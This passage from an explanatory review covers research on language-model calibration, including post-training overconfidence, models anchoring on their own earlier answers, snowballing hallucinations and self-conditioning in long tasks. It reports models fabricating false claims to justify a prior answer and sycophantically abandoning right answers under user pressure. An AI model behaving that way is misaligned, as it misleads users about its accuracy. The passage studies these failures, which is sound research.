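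It remains to ask whether the adjustment is easy to learn. It applies to whole replies, but the model can only change next-token probabilities. For each possible next token $v$ the new probability has to be

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,\bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g(v)\,\bigr]$$

where $g(v)$ is the probability that the reply will end in the top class if $v$ comes next. (This is the quantity $p_{k+1}(a \mid v)$ from the martingale argument, for the answer that was most probable at the outset.) To bring 0.7 down to 0.6, $e^{\tau}$ must be about 0.643. Suppose the first token is either one that leads to the top answer 90% of the time or one that leads there 20% of the time, with probabilities of 0.714 and 0.286. The formula lowers the first of these to 0.646 and raises the second to 0.354, and makes further corrections at later tokens.

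So the model has to estimate $g$ from the first token on, before it has written anything. It needs to know which answer it is likely to give, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from these estimates. It is a conjecture that a model with such estimates would learn the adjustment in training. The full argument has a proof for the step at one end, partial results for the other two steps, and experiments for the whole.

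### Three predictions

The first prediction is that base models are calibrated over meanings when they answer directly, because a model can usually predict from the question what sort of answer it will give. The second is that reinforcement learning can disrupt this calibration, because it samples replies from the model and makes the rewarded ones more probable, which doesn't minimise the loss that the proof needs. The third is that reasoning before the answer can disrupt it too, even in a base model. In a hard mathematics problem, the model can't predict its answer before it has done the working.

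The first prediction is much easier to refute than the other two, which cover cases where the theory only gives no reason to expect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that a well-calibrated assistant would not refute the theory.

### The main experiment

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruct (post-trained) models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions per set and sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 1. They extracted most of the mathematical answers with simple parsing and used a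 second language model to extract and group the rest. They measured error with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids hard boundaries between confidence groups.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in both the short and the sentence style. The errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern, and some of its oddities:

| Model size | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruct, short | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, reasoning |
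|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 means that nearly all the replies to a question agreed and nearly all were wrong. A parser that mistook the same piece of formatting for the answer every time would produce the same result, so the large errors in the "Instruct, short" column are weaker evidence than they seem. The instruct models did better with reasoning than the base models did, so the two supposed sources of harm aren't simply additive. Post-training also doesn't always do damage. Ministral-8B-Instruct, a small model from Mistral, had errors of 0.017 and 0.020 in two of the three reply styles on the same problems, and 0.138 in the third.

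Reasoning made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over other answers was often modest. If 60% of the replies agree on an answer and such answers are right 98% of the time, the agreement rate understates the accuracy by 38 percentage points. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. So even when the answer distribution is measured properly over many traces, it can be too spread out or too concentrated for an answer's share of the replies to serve as its probability of being right.

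Calibration didn't improve with accuracy among base models that answered directly. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including Kadavath and colleagues', found that larger base models were better calibrated. The results may differ because the earlier studies measured the probability of a single token.

Two smaller tests address the mechanism more directly. One compares three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as the first stage of training, and that version stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model. The version also trained on preferences was markedly less well calibrated. This is what the theory predicts, though the test covers only one family of models.

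The other test measures whether a model can predict its own answers. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them on GSM8K to produce the distribution of final answers straight from the question. They did this for all three reply styles, which gives 15 cases. Prediction failed in six cases, the five with reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences, and these were also the cases with large calibration errors. The correlation supports the theory, but much of it comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which differ in other ways too. The test needs no answer key, so one could in principle use it to predict whether a model will be calibrated on a set of questions before anyone knows the answers.

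### Why rewards push towards overconfidence

The training objective affects whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy. Suppose that on a group of questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But under a reward of 1 for each right answer, that model would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always answered A would average 0.6. The reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, even though it is right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as an incentive to guess when uncertain. Benchmarks add to the incentive, because most score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can't lower the score (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

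Training on human preferences can have a similar effect, even though it uses no answer key. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that such training makes outputs less diverse. Less diverse samples agree more often, whether or not they are right.

How much of the damage is due to the training itself, and how much to the chat format? Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities of the answer letters. They ran each instruct model both with its chat markers and without them, on the plain prompt they gave the base model. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

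| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruct model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruct model, chat markers | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the average increase was present without any chat markers. Individual models varied widely. In the full chat format, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. The instruct models had been through several kinds of post-training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues widened their claim between versions. In the preprint's abstract they attribute the miscalibration to reinforcement learning, and in the published paper's abstract (2026) they attribute it to instruction tuning in general. The theory supports the narrower claim better, because it doesn't predict that fine-tuning on example replies harms calibration,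 at least for questions like those in the examples.

Müller and colleagues examined the distribution of probabilities, which the GPT-4 report had left out. Across five model families and four multiple-choice sets, many instruct models, though not Mistral's, put almost all their probability on one letter for nearly every question. The team distinguish this polarisation from ordinary overconfidence. One can correct a model that always gives 0.8 when it should give 0.7, but no correction can recover the difference between easy and hard questions from a model that gives 0.99 to its answer every time.

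### Conflicting evidence about reasoning

The same benchmark provides the most direct challenge to the second and third predictions. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 replies from up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly in science and mathematics. For the agreement measure, they used only instruct and reasoning models, and average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to about 2,400 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. They found that agreement among ten sampled replies matched accuracy well across model families and tasks, although the theory gives no reason to expect good calibration in this setting.

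Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of the Apple findings, and in one sense it is, since agreement over meanings still tracked accuracy where token probabilities did not. But Nakkiran and colleagues found poor calibration in this kind of case. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. On the multiple-choice sets, Müller and colleagues had models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the replies fell into two classes instead of an open-ended range of answers. Their main summary is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence groups, which can miss underconfidence. If answers with agreement rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 were right 90%, 94% and 98% of the time, the correlation would be 1. But they report that the calibration plots also look well aligned, so this can't be the whole explanation. Different models, question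 sets and prompts could account for the rest. For now it seems safest to take the third prediction literally, as a claim that reasoning can break calibration, and to check whether it does in each case.

The benchmark also measured the probability of the final answer letter after a reasoning trace. Traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral favored one option early, and nearly all the final probability went to a single letter. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options, and the final probabilities were more spread out. These two models were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. An answer-token probability near 1 is therefore common after reasoning but not inevitable. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the results, but they could not test this because the developers don't publish the details.

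### Training methods that reward calibration

If a reward for right answers encourages overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model write a confidence $q$ along with its answer, and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward, which is a rule that pays best when $q$ is the true probability of being right. One such rule is the Brier score, a penalty of $(q - 1)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

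$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. With 1 point for a right answer, an honest model then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so better answers still pay more.

Some proper scoring rules reward bad answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives the logarithmic score as an example. With that score, a model that states 50% confidence in an answer with an even chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The method's guarantee therefore requires a bounded rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on the Brier score, and uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

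*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a simpler penalty, the absolute difference between the probability of the chosen option and 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong. This isn't a proper scoring rule. When the model is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.48 for a probability of 0.6 but only 0.40 for a probability of 1, so the penalty would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

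*Beyond Binary Rewards* and *RL-ARC* train the confidence that a model states in words. A model could learn to write "60%" accurately while its samples still agreed 95% of the time, so neither method necessarily restores calibration over meanings. Raising the temperature changes the samples themselves, usually making them agree less. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, 2025) reports that a single well-chosen temperature improves calibration over meanings in question answering. Choosing that temperature requires questions with known answers, and the chosen value may not suit other questions.

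### Calibration belongs to a set of questions

The theory's proof applies only if the model's training text has the same distribution as the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that modern training data are broad enough that base models behave as if this were true on ordinary trivia and mathematics. They expect this to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around popular misconceptions that human-written text often repeats. They also suggest that, to be calibrated on several sets of questions at once, a model must be able to identify which set a question belongs to as well as predict its own answers.

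Calibration errors that cancel out in one set of questions can reappear when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model has an agreement rate of 0.8 on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so its calibration is perfect over the whole set. Suppose also that 100 of the questions included a misleading hint from the user, and that the model got only 44 of those right, along with 756 of the other 900. On the questions with hints, it is overconfident by 36 points. Its overall calibration error would be larger in a service whose users often gave such hints, although neither the model nor its overall test score had changed.

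Most of the calibration tests above use a single question after a fixed prompt. A conversation adds earlier answers, corrections and disagreement, and each of these can change both the probabilities the model gives its answers and its accuracy. If the probabilities and the accuracy don't change by the same amount, a model that was calibrated on the first turn won't be calibrated on the third.

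## Experiments that show or hide the model's own earlier answer

In the second turn of a conversation, the context includes the model's first answer, which may make the model more likely to give that answer again. Comparing the two turns can't isolate this effect, because the user's new message also changes the context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a preprint from Google DeepMind and University College London, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared second turns that showed the earlier answer with nearly identical ones that left it out.

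### The two-turn experiment

The model, in most of the tests Gemma 3 12B from Google, first answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt repeats this exchange, describes advice from another language model and asks for a final answer. The researchers varied three things in the second prompt:

- The model's earlier answer is visible or replaced by "xx".
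- The adviser gives the same answer, the opposite answer or none.
- The adviser's stated accuracy is 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. The adviser was fictional, and the researchers chose its answers and accuracy to fit each condition.

The researchers read the logits of the two option letters right after "My answer is:" in the model's reply, and converted them to confidence scores with a softmax at a temperature of 3.3. They chose this temperature because it gave the lowest expected calibration error (0.09) on 40,000 separate questions, of which the model answered 75.6% correctly. A gap of 5 between the two logits gives a probability of 0.993 at temperature 1, but a confidence of 0.82 at temperature 3.3. Every shift in confidence therefore differs in size from the shift in the raw token probability.

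Unlike a person, who usually remembers their first answer when asked a question again, a language model has no record of an earlier answer outside its context. The researchers could therefore measure the model's confidence in the first turn and then remove its answer from the context. In both turns, they tracked its confidence in the option it had picked first, even when its final answer was the other one.

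### What a visible answer changes

Across all the advice conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. These averages combine very different cases. The last column of the table below shows how far the model's final confidence in its first choice was above or below a Bayesian benchmark.

| Advice | Earlier answer | Changed its answer | Confidence compared with benchmark |
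|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| None | Visible | 0% | +0.21 |
| Same | Hidden | near 0% | +0.05 |
| Same | Visible | 0% | +0.09 |
| Opposite | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Opposite | Visible | 39.2% | +0.09 |

(The 12% follows from the overall average and the other two rates for hidden answers.)

The clearest comparison is between the two conditions without advice. When the model could see its earlier answer, it never switched in 12,000 trials. When that answer was hidden, the model in effect answered the question afresh, and it chose the other option about one time in eight. Random sampling alone could produce that much variation, since two independent draws differ 13% of the time if one option has a probability of 0.93.

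The model's own answer adds no evidence about the city, because it came from the same weights and the same question, so showing it should not have changed the model's confidence. Confidence stayed the same when the answer was hidden but ended up 0.21 too high when it was visible. A token probability from a second turn can therefore overstate the model's certainty even if the user has added nothing. The same can happen when a researcher asks for an answer repeatedly within one context.

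### How far advice should move confidence

Advice is evidence, so confidence ought to change when an adviser speaks up. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. With $c$ for the confidence before the advice, $c'$ for the confidence after it and $q$ for the adviser's accuracy, opposing advice on a two-option question should change the odds to

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

When the advice agrees, the last fraction is inverted. For example, a confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds fall to 4 × 3/7 = 1.71, a confidence of 0.63. If the same adviser agrees, the odds rise to 4 × 7/3 = 9.33, a confidence of 0.90.

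The drop is 17 percentage points and the rise only 10, although the two pieces of evidence are equally strong. Both change the log-odds by 0.85, but the rise is smaller in percentage points because confidence can't go above 1. Across the six accuracies in the experiment, an ideal observer who starts at a confidence of 0.8 would lose an average of 31 percentage points when the adviser disagrees and gain an average of 11 when it agrees.

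Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model gives too much weight to opposing advice, but the raw changes in confidence can't establish this. They cite the difference between two weights in a regression on the change in confidence. Opposing advice had a weight of −0.41 with the answer hidden, and agreeing advice had a weight of 0.17. The first weight is about 2.4 times the size of the second, but the ratio for the ideal observer in the example is even higher, at nearly 3.

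The comparison with the benchmark is better evidence. With the answer hidden, confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.10 times as far after agreeing advice. These ratios also use percentage points, so they aren't wholly fair either. Suppose a model starts at 0.8 confidence, gets advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time, and triples the weight of all advice in log-odds. Its confidence would move 3.3 times as far as it should after opposing advice, but only 1.8 times as far after agreeing advice. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from the ceiling at 100%, though a ratio as low as 1.10 suggests that the model gave agreeing advice roughly its proper weight.

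The most convincing evidence of overreaction doesn't compare drops with rises at all. An ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With an adviser of 70% accuracy, it would switch at a confidence of 0.65 and stay at 0.75. The researchers estimated the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time when its answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed:

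| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Observed switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-option question. The model still usually changed its answer when its confidence in that answer was below 0.77. Naming the other option was apparently enough to sway it, much as a user can sway a model by disagreeing without giving a reason.

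The benchmark assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, but they may not be, because the prompt described an adviser trained on exactly the same dataset. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, the adviser is right 70% of the time, and both are right 65% of the time, instead of the 56% that independence implies. Opposition should then lower the model's confidence only from 0.80 to 0.75, and agreement should raise it only to 0.81. Shared mistakes would therefore make the model's reaction to opposition look even more excessive.

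When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, confidence was only 0.09 above the benchmark. The gap was small because two errors partly cancelled. The visible answer raised confidence, and the opposing advice lowered it too much. If the experiment had never hidden the answer, neither error would have been detected and the model would have seemed to update sensibly.

### Copying and attribution

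The model might keep a visible answer only because copying it is easy. To test this, the researchers asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model could do perfectly, and in some conversations displayed the wrong number as the model's earlier answer. The model replaced the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, averaged over the kinds of advice, and replaced a displayed right answer in 8.8%, so it must have processed the question again, at least in most trials. Copying therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still play some part on the latitude questions, where the model is less sure and has less basis for overriding the displayed answer.

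Another possible explanation is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts, like the earlier answer, were in the context. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. This gap was 16 points, compared with the original 19, so most of the effect remained. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the two gaps differ significantly.

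The effect disappeared when the second prompt attributed the earlier answer to a different language model. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible. The evidence would justify nearly the opposite pattern, because another model's answer might contain independent information, while the model's own answer does not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own choices.

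A model's "own" answer here is any answer that the prompt presents as the model's. In the even-number test, the model hadn't written the wrong answers attributed to it. When the answers were attributed to another model instead, the answering model was also told that the first model's accuracy was unknown and invited to change "the original answer of LLM 1". That wording may itself have encouraged switching, so the test is clearer evidence that framing matters than of why it matters.

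In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang et al. (2025) also found that the bias of language models used as evaluators towards earlier choices varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and how much of the context remained. The bias was stronger when the models appeared to be in control of the choice, and it may be weaker in larger models.

### How far the result extends

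Three other models kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. Hiding the answer raised the change rate by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. OpenAI didn't provide o1-preview's logits, so the researchers could count its changed answers but couldn't measure its confidence. They also gave it only 150 questions per condition.

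GPT-4o was especially sensitive to opposition. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones, so showing the model its earlier answer barely reduced switching. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek didn't follow the advice and switched more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). Because these effects differed in size and, in DeepSeek's case, in direction, they can't be assumed for an untested model.

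The findings seem to extend beyond two-option questions. The researchers also used a four-option version of the SimpleQA questions and fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's confidence. A visible answer multiplied the odds of the first choice by about four, which would raise a confidence of 0.6 to 0.86. The fitted model also predicted the results well on multiple-choice mathematics problems. But all these tasks had fixed options and ended in a single letter or number. In ordinary conversation, an earlier answer often comes with reasons, and advice seldom comes with a stated accuracy.

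More recently, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without reasoning. After each model answered a multiple-choice question, a second prompt showed it the answer and let it either commit to that answer or replace it with "I don't know". When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, rescaled answer-token probabilities from the first turn were higher for the right answer in 62% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence that models stated in words was higher for the right answer in only 51% to 68% of pairs, but was usually better at predicting whether the model would commit. Because the second prompt always showed the answer, the study doesn't test whether a visible answer still raises confidence in newer models. But its results suggest that the probability is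 worth recording before the answer enters the context.

### False claims that follow a wrong answer

An earlier answer can also affect the quality of what comes next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. More than 95% of replies began with "Yes" or "No", followed by the explanation. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

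The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 questions each about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT answered 39.9% correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly. The researchers then asked each model about every false claim from its own explanations, in a new session that did not include the wrong answer. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had written many of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, although they could identify the claims as false when that answer was not in the context.

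This comparison is less controlled than the one with hidden latitudes, because the new session also changed the question. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than deciding whether 9677 is prime. The correct answer to every check question was "no", so any tendency to answer "no" would have raised the rejection rates. Still, GPT-4 often wrongly answered "yes" to the questions about senators and flights, so such a tendency can't explain all of its results.

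When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models reasoned before answering, and errors disappeared from the senator questions and fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But a false step in the reasoning could have the same effect as a false first word. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong replies still contained a claim that it rejected in a separate session. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 didn't help. Both models are now old, and current reasoning models normally write a trace before they answer, so an unsupported "yes" at the start is less common than it was in 2023.

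### Errors in long tasks

In a long task, a model's context fills with its own earlier results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

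Mistakes accumulate even if the chance of making one stays the same at each step. With an accuracy of 0.99 per step, the chance of making no mistakes falls to about half after 69 steps. The researchers therefore scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the task went on.

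Accuracy may fall over many turns because long contexts are harder to handle, or because errors in the context make further errors more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's earlier outputs with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. With the same length and more errors, it was lower still. Because the researchers placed the errors themselves, difficult questions can't explain the additional decline.

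They suspect that this follows from training to predict text. A page with several mistakes is more likely to contain another, so a good predictor of text would expect one. Suppose a table of sums comes either from a careful writer who gets 1% of them wrong or from a careless one who gets 30% wrong, and both are equally likely at first. The expected error rate for the next sum is 15.5%. After a single mistake, the careless writer is 30 times as likely as the careful one, and the expected error rate rises to 29%. That would be the right prediction for a document by an unknown writer, but it is harmful in an assistant that should give the right total.

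Larger models completed more steps but were no less affected by errors in their history. Models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that a counter the model wrote out and increased by one each turn stayed accurate where the running total had failed. Adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits, so simpler records may not show the same decline as the running total.

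Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for a similar pattern in long factual replies that the models wrote freely. He had another language model check each claim by web search, then compared the rate of false or unsupported claims right after another such claim with the rate right after a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 to 1.71 in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The larger models made fewer false or unsupported claims overall. After a supported claim, the rate fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest of these, which implies a fall from about 80% to about 50% after a false or unsupported claim.

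The ratio for the smallest model had little room to rise, since a rate of 74% can't double. Odds avoid this problem and show the same trend. An unsupported claim multiplied the odds of another by about 1.4 in the smallest model and 2.4 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence that one error causes the next is weaker than in the running-total experiment, because an obscure topic can itself produce several errors. The pattern persisted in replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which controls for the difficulty of the topic as a whole but not for a hard passage within it.

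Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. Software compared their token probabilities with a stronger model's and shifted probability away from tokens where the two differed by an unusually large or small amount. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the errors that would have followed. This is evidence that the text between the claims helps cause the later errors, but the stronger model's probabilities also influenced that text, so the figures don't show how many errors the weaker models could have avoided alone.

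Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled alternatives differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Disagreement between samples was therefore a weaker sign of error for most of the unsupported claims, because an earlier error was already in the context.

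## Experiments that change what the user says

Because the model did not sample the user's message, the message can move the probability of an answer by any amount. Zhang and colleagues studied a simple case, in which a chat model answers a factual question and the user then complains about the answer. They compared the model's confidence with its accuracy before and after the complaint.

### Calibration at each turn

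The models answered in a few words, and the main measure of confidence was the length-normalised probability of the reply. Software then sent one of eight complaints at random, among them "Are you certain about that?", "That doesn't sound right to me" and a suggestion of some other answer. Zhang and colleagues compute the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for the answers from each turn $T$ and call the result ECE@T. Pooling the turns can hide poor calibration at a particular turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the ECE was 26.41% at the second turn but 9.36% over all turns together. The figures from the third turn on are harder to interpret because each conversation ended once the model changed its answer, so they cover only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

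The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's ECE, as a percentage, at the first and second turns. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, SciQ of science exam questions, and NQ of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply | 6.43 → 26.41 | 7.32 → 21.56 | 24.12 → 34.97 |
| Confidence stated in words | 21.96 → 41.72 | 15.12 → 32.09 | 41.67 → 51.12 |
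| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 22.87 → 32.47 | 18.19 → 22.37 | 32.75 → 43.53 |
| Agreement between samples | 19.77 → 28.10 | 32.98 → 30.10 | 20.94 → 21.79 |
| Trained network (described below) | 5.04 → 2.31 | 5.39 → 6.39 | 5.18 → 6.07 |

By these figures, the reply probability's error on NQ rose by 10.85 points, but the paper's text gives 10.30. The mismatch matters little, since the text and table agree on the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues say they tried five random seeds and reported the best calibration results, so a typical run may have been worse.

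After the complaint, the model was overconfident, partly because it gave up many right answers and corrected few wrong ones. But the complaint also raised the probabilities themselves. When Zhang and colleagues scored the second-turn answers with only the original question in the context, the ECE was 8.13% instead of 26.41%, in a comparison whose other figures match the TriviaQA runs. For Qwen2.5 7B it was 24.65% instead of 33.38%, and for Gemma 2 9B 10.28% instead of 15.46%.

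A complaint can have this effect even if it gives no evidence for the new answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a complaint leads it to rule out the top answer. The second answer's probability then rises from 0.2 to 0.67, because the two remaining probabilities have to add up to 1. We don't know whether this explains the measured overconfidence, but it fits the finding that the same answers looked much less certain without the complaint.

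Even when confidence rose between the two turns, an average of 23.7% of conversations went from a right answer to a wrong one. Treating a rise as a warning sign would also require knowing that this share is lower when confidence falls.

None of the other untrained measures solved the problem. Confidence stated in words got worse by about as much as the reply probability did, and it was worse to begin with. Agreement between samples changed least, by about 2 points on average, but its error was already near 25% before the complaint, and in Qwen2.5 7B its error on TriviaQA rose from 15.04% to 25.51%. Sampling more replies can't undo the effect of a complaint when every sample has the complaint in its context, because the agreement rate then measures how consistently the model answers a user who has just objected.

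### A trained correction

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a small two-layer network that takes the language model's final hidden vectors, averaged over the input tokens, and outputs a confidence. The language model stays frozen. Training can't minimise ECE directly because sorting answers into groups isn't a smooth operation. The researchers instead group the training answers by turn and reply probability, then train the network to predict each group's accuracy. Across three models and three question sets, the network's second-turn error ranged from 2.29% to 9.15%. A version that ignored the turn when forming the groups still had an error of 21.29% for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

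The network can be well calibrated at each turn without separating right answers from wrong ones well. The Brier score, which measures both, improved from 0.222 to 0.200 on TriviaQA for the same model. A network that always returned 0.5 would score 0.25.

The network worked nearly as well on SciQ and NQ after training on TriviaQA alone, which suggests it can handle new questions, but the complaints came from the same eight scripts. If real users complained mostly about wrong answers, accuracy after a complaint would follow a different pattern, and the network would need new training data. All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and date from 2024.

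### Evidence, doubt and a new question

The scripted complaints give no reasons, and the software picked them without regard to whether the answer was right, so a well-calibrated model should have ignored them. Real messages are more varied. If the model has answered "Canberra", a user might write that the national parliament sits in Sydney. This claim is false, but it is still evidence, and it should move the distribution according to how reliable its source is. A user who writes "I'd have said Sydney" only expresses a doubt, which should hardly move the distribution. A user who writes "I meant the largest city" has changed the question. "Sydney" is then the right answer, and the new probability of "Canberra" should no longer be judged against the earlier one.

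All three messages can lead to the same change of answer, so counting changed answers doesn't show what the model responded to. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) therefore varies evidence and pressure independently. Each of its 36 scenarios has a fixed proposition, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. The prompt adds a relevant fact, a request from an interested party who offers no new fact, both, or neither. The effect of pressure is the change it produces, averaged over the cases with and without the evidence, and the effect of evidence is calculated in the same way.

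A model that moves 20 points towards the user in half the scenarios and 20 points away in the other half has a net effect of zero, so Guo and Cui also record the absolute change. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and, for some questions, Gemma 3 12B, some instructions to resist pressure made models move against the user's request instead of staying put. Such a model is still reacting to a message that contains no evidence, but it would score well on a test that only counted agreement. Many of the broad differences between models also changed with the sampling settings, the response format or the choice of neutral message, so a ranking of models from one such test might not hold under a different setup.

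A user's objections can sway a model even when the context contains evidence against them. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) kept the evidence fixed while the user disagreed with it. Richer evidence helped 19 models when the user was neutral, but many still moved away from what the evidence supported when the user objected.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both kinds of response in the same models. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view at the expense of accuracy.) When the first answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer, either as a note or in the form "I think" followed by the same text. The averages over four question sets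 were:

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it after the same text as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

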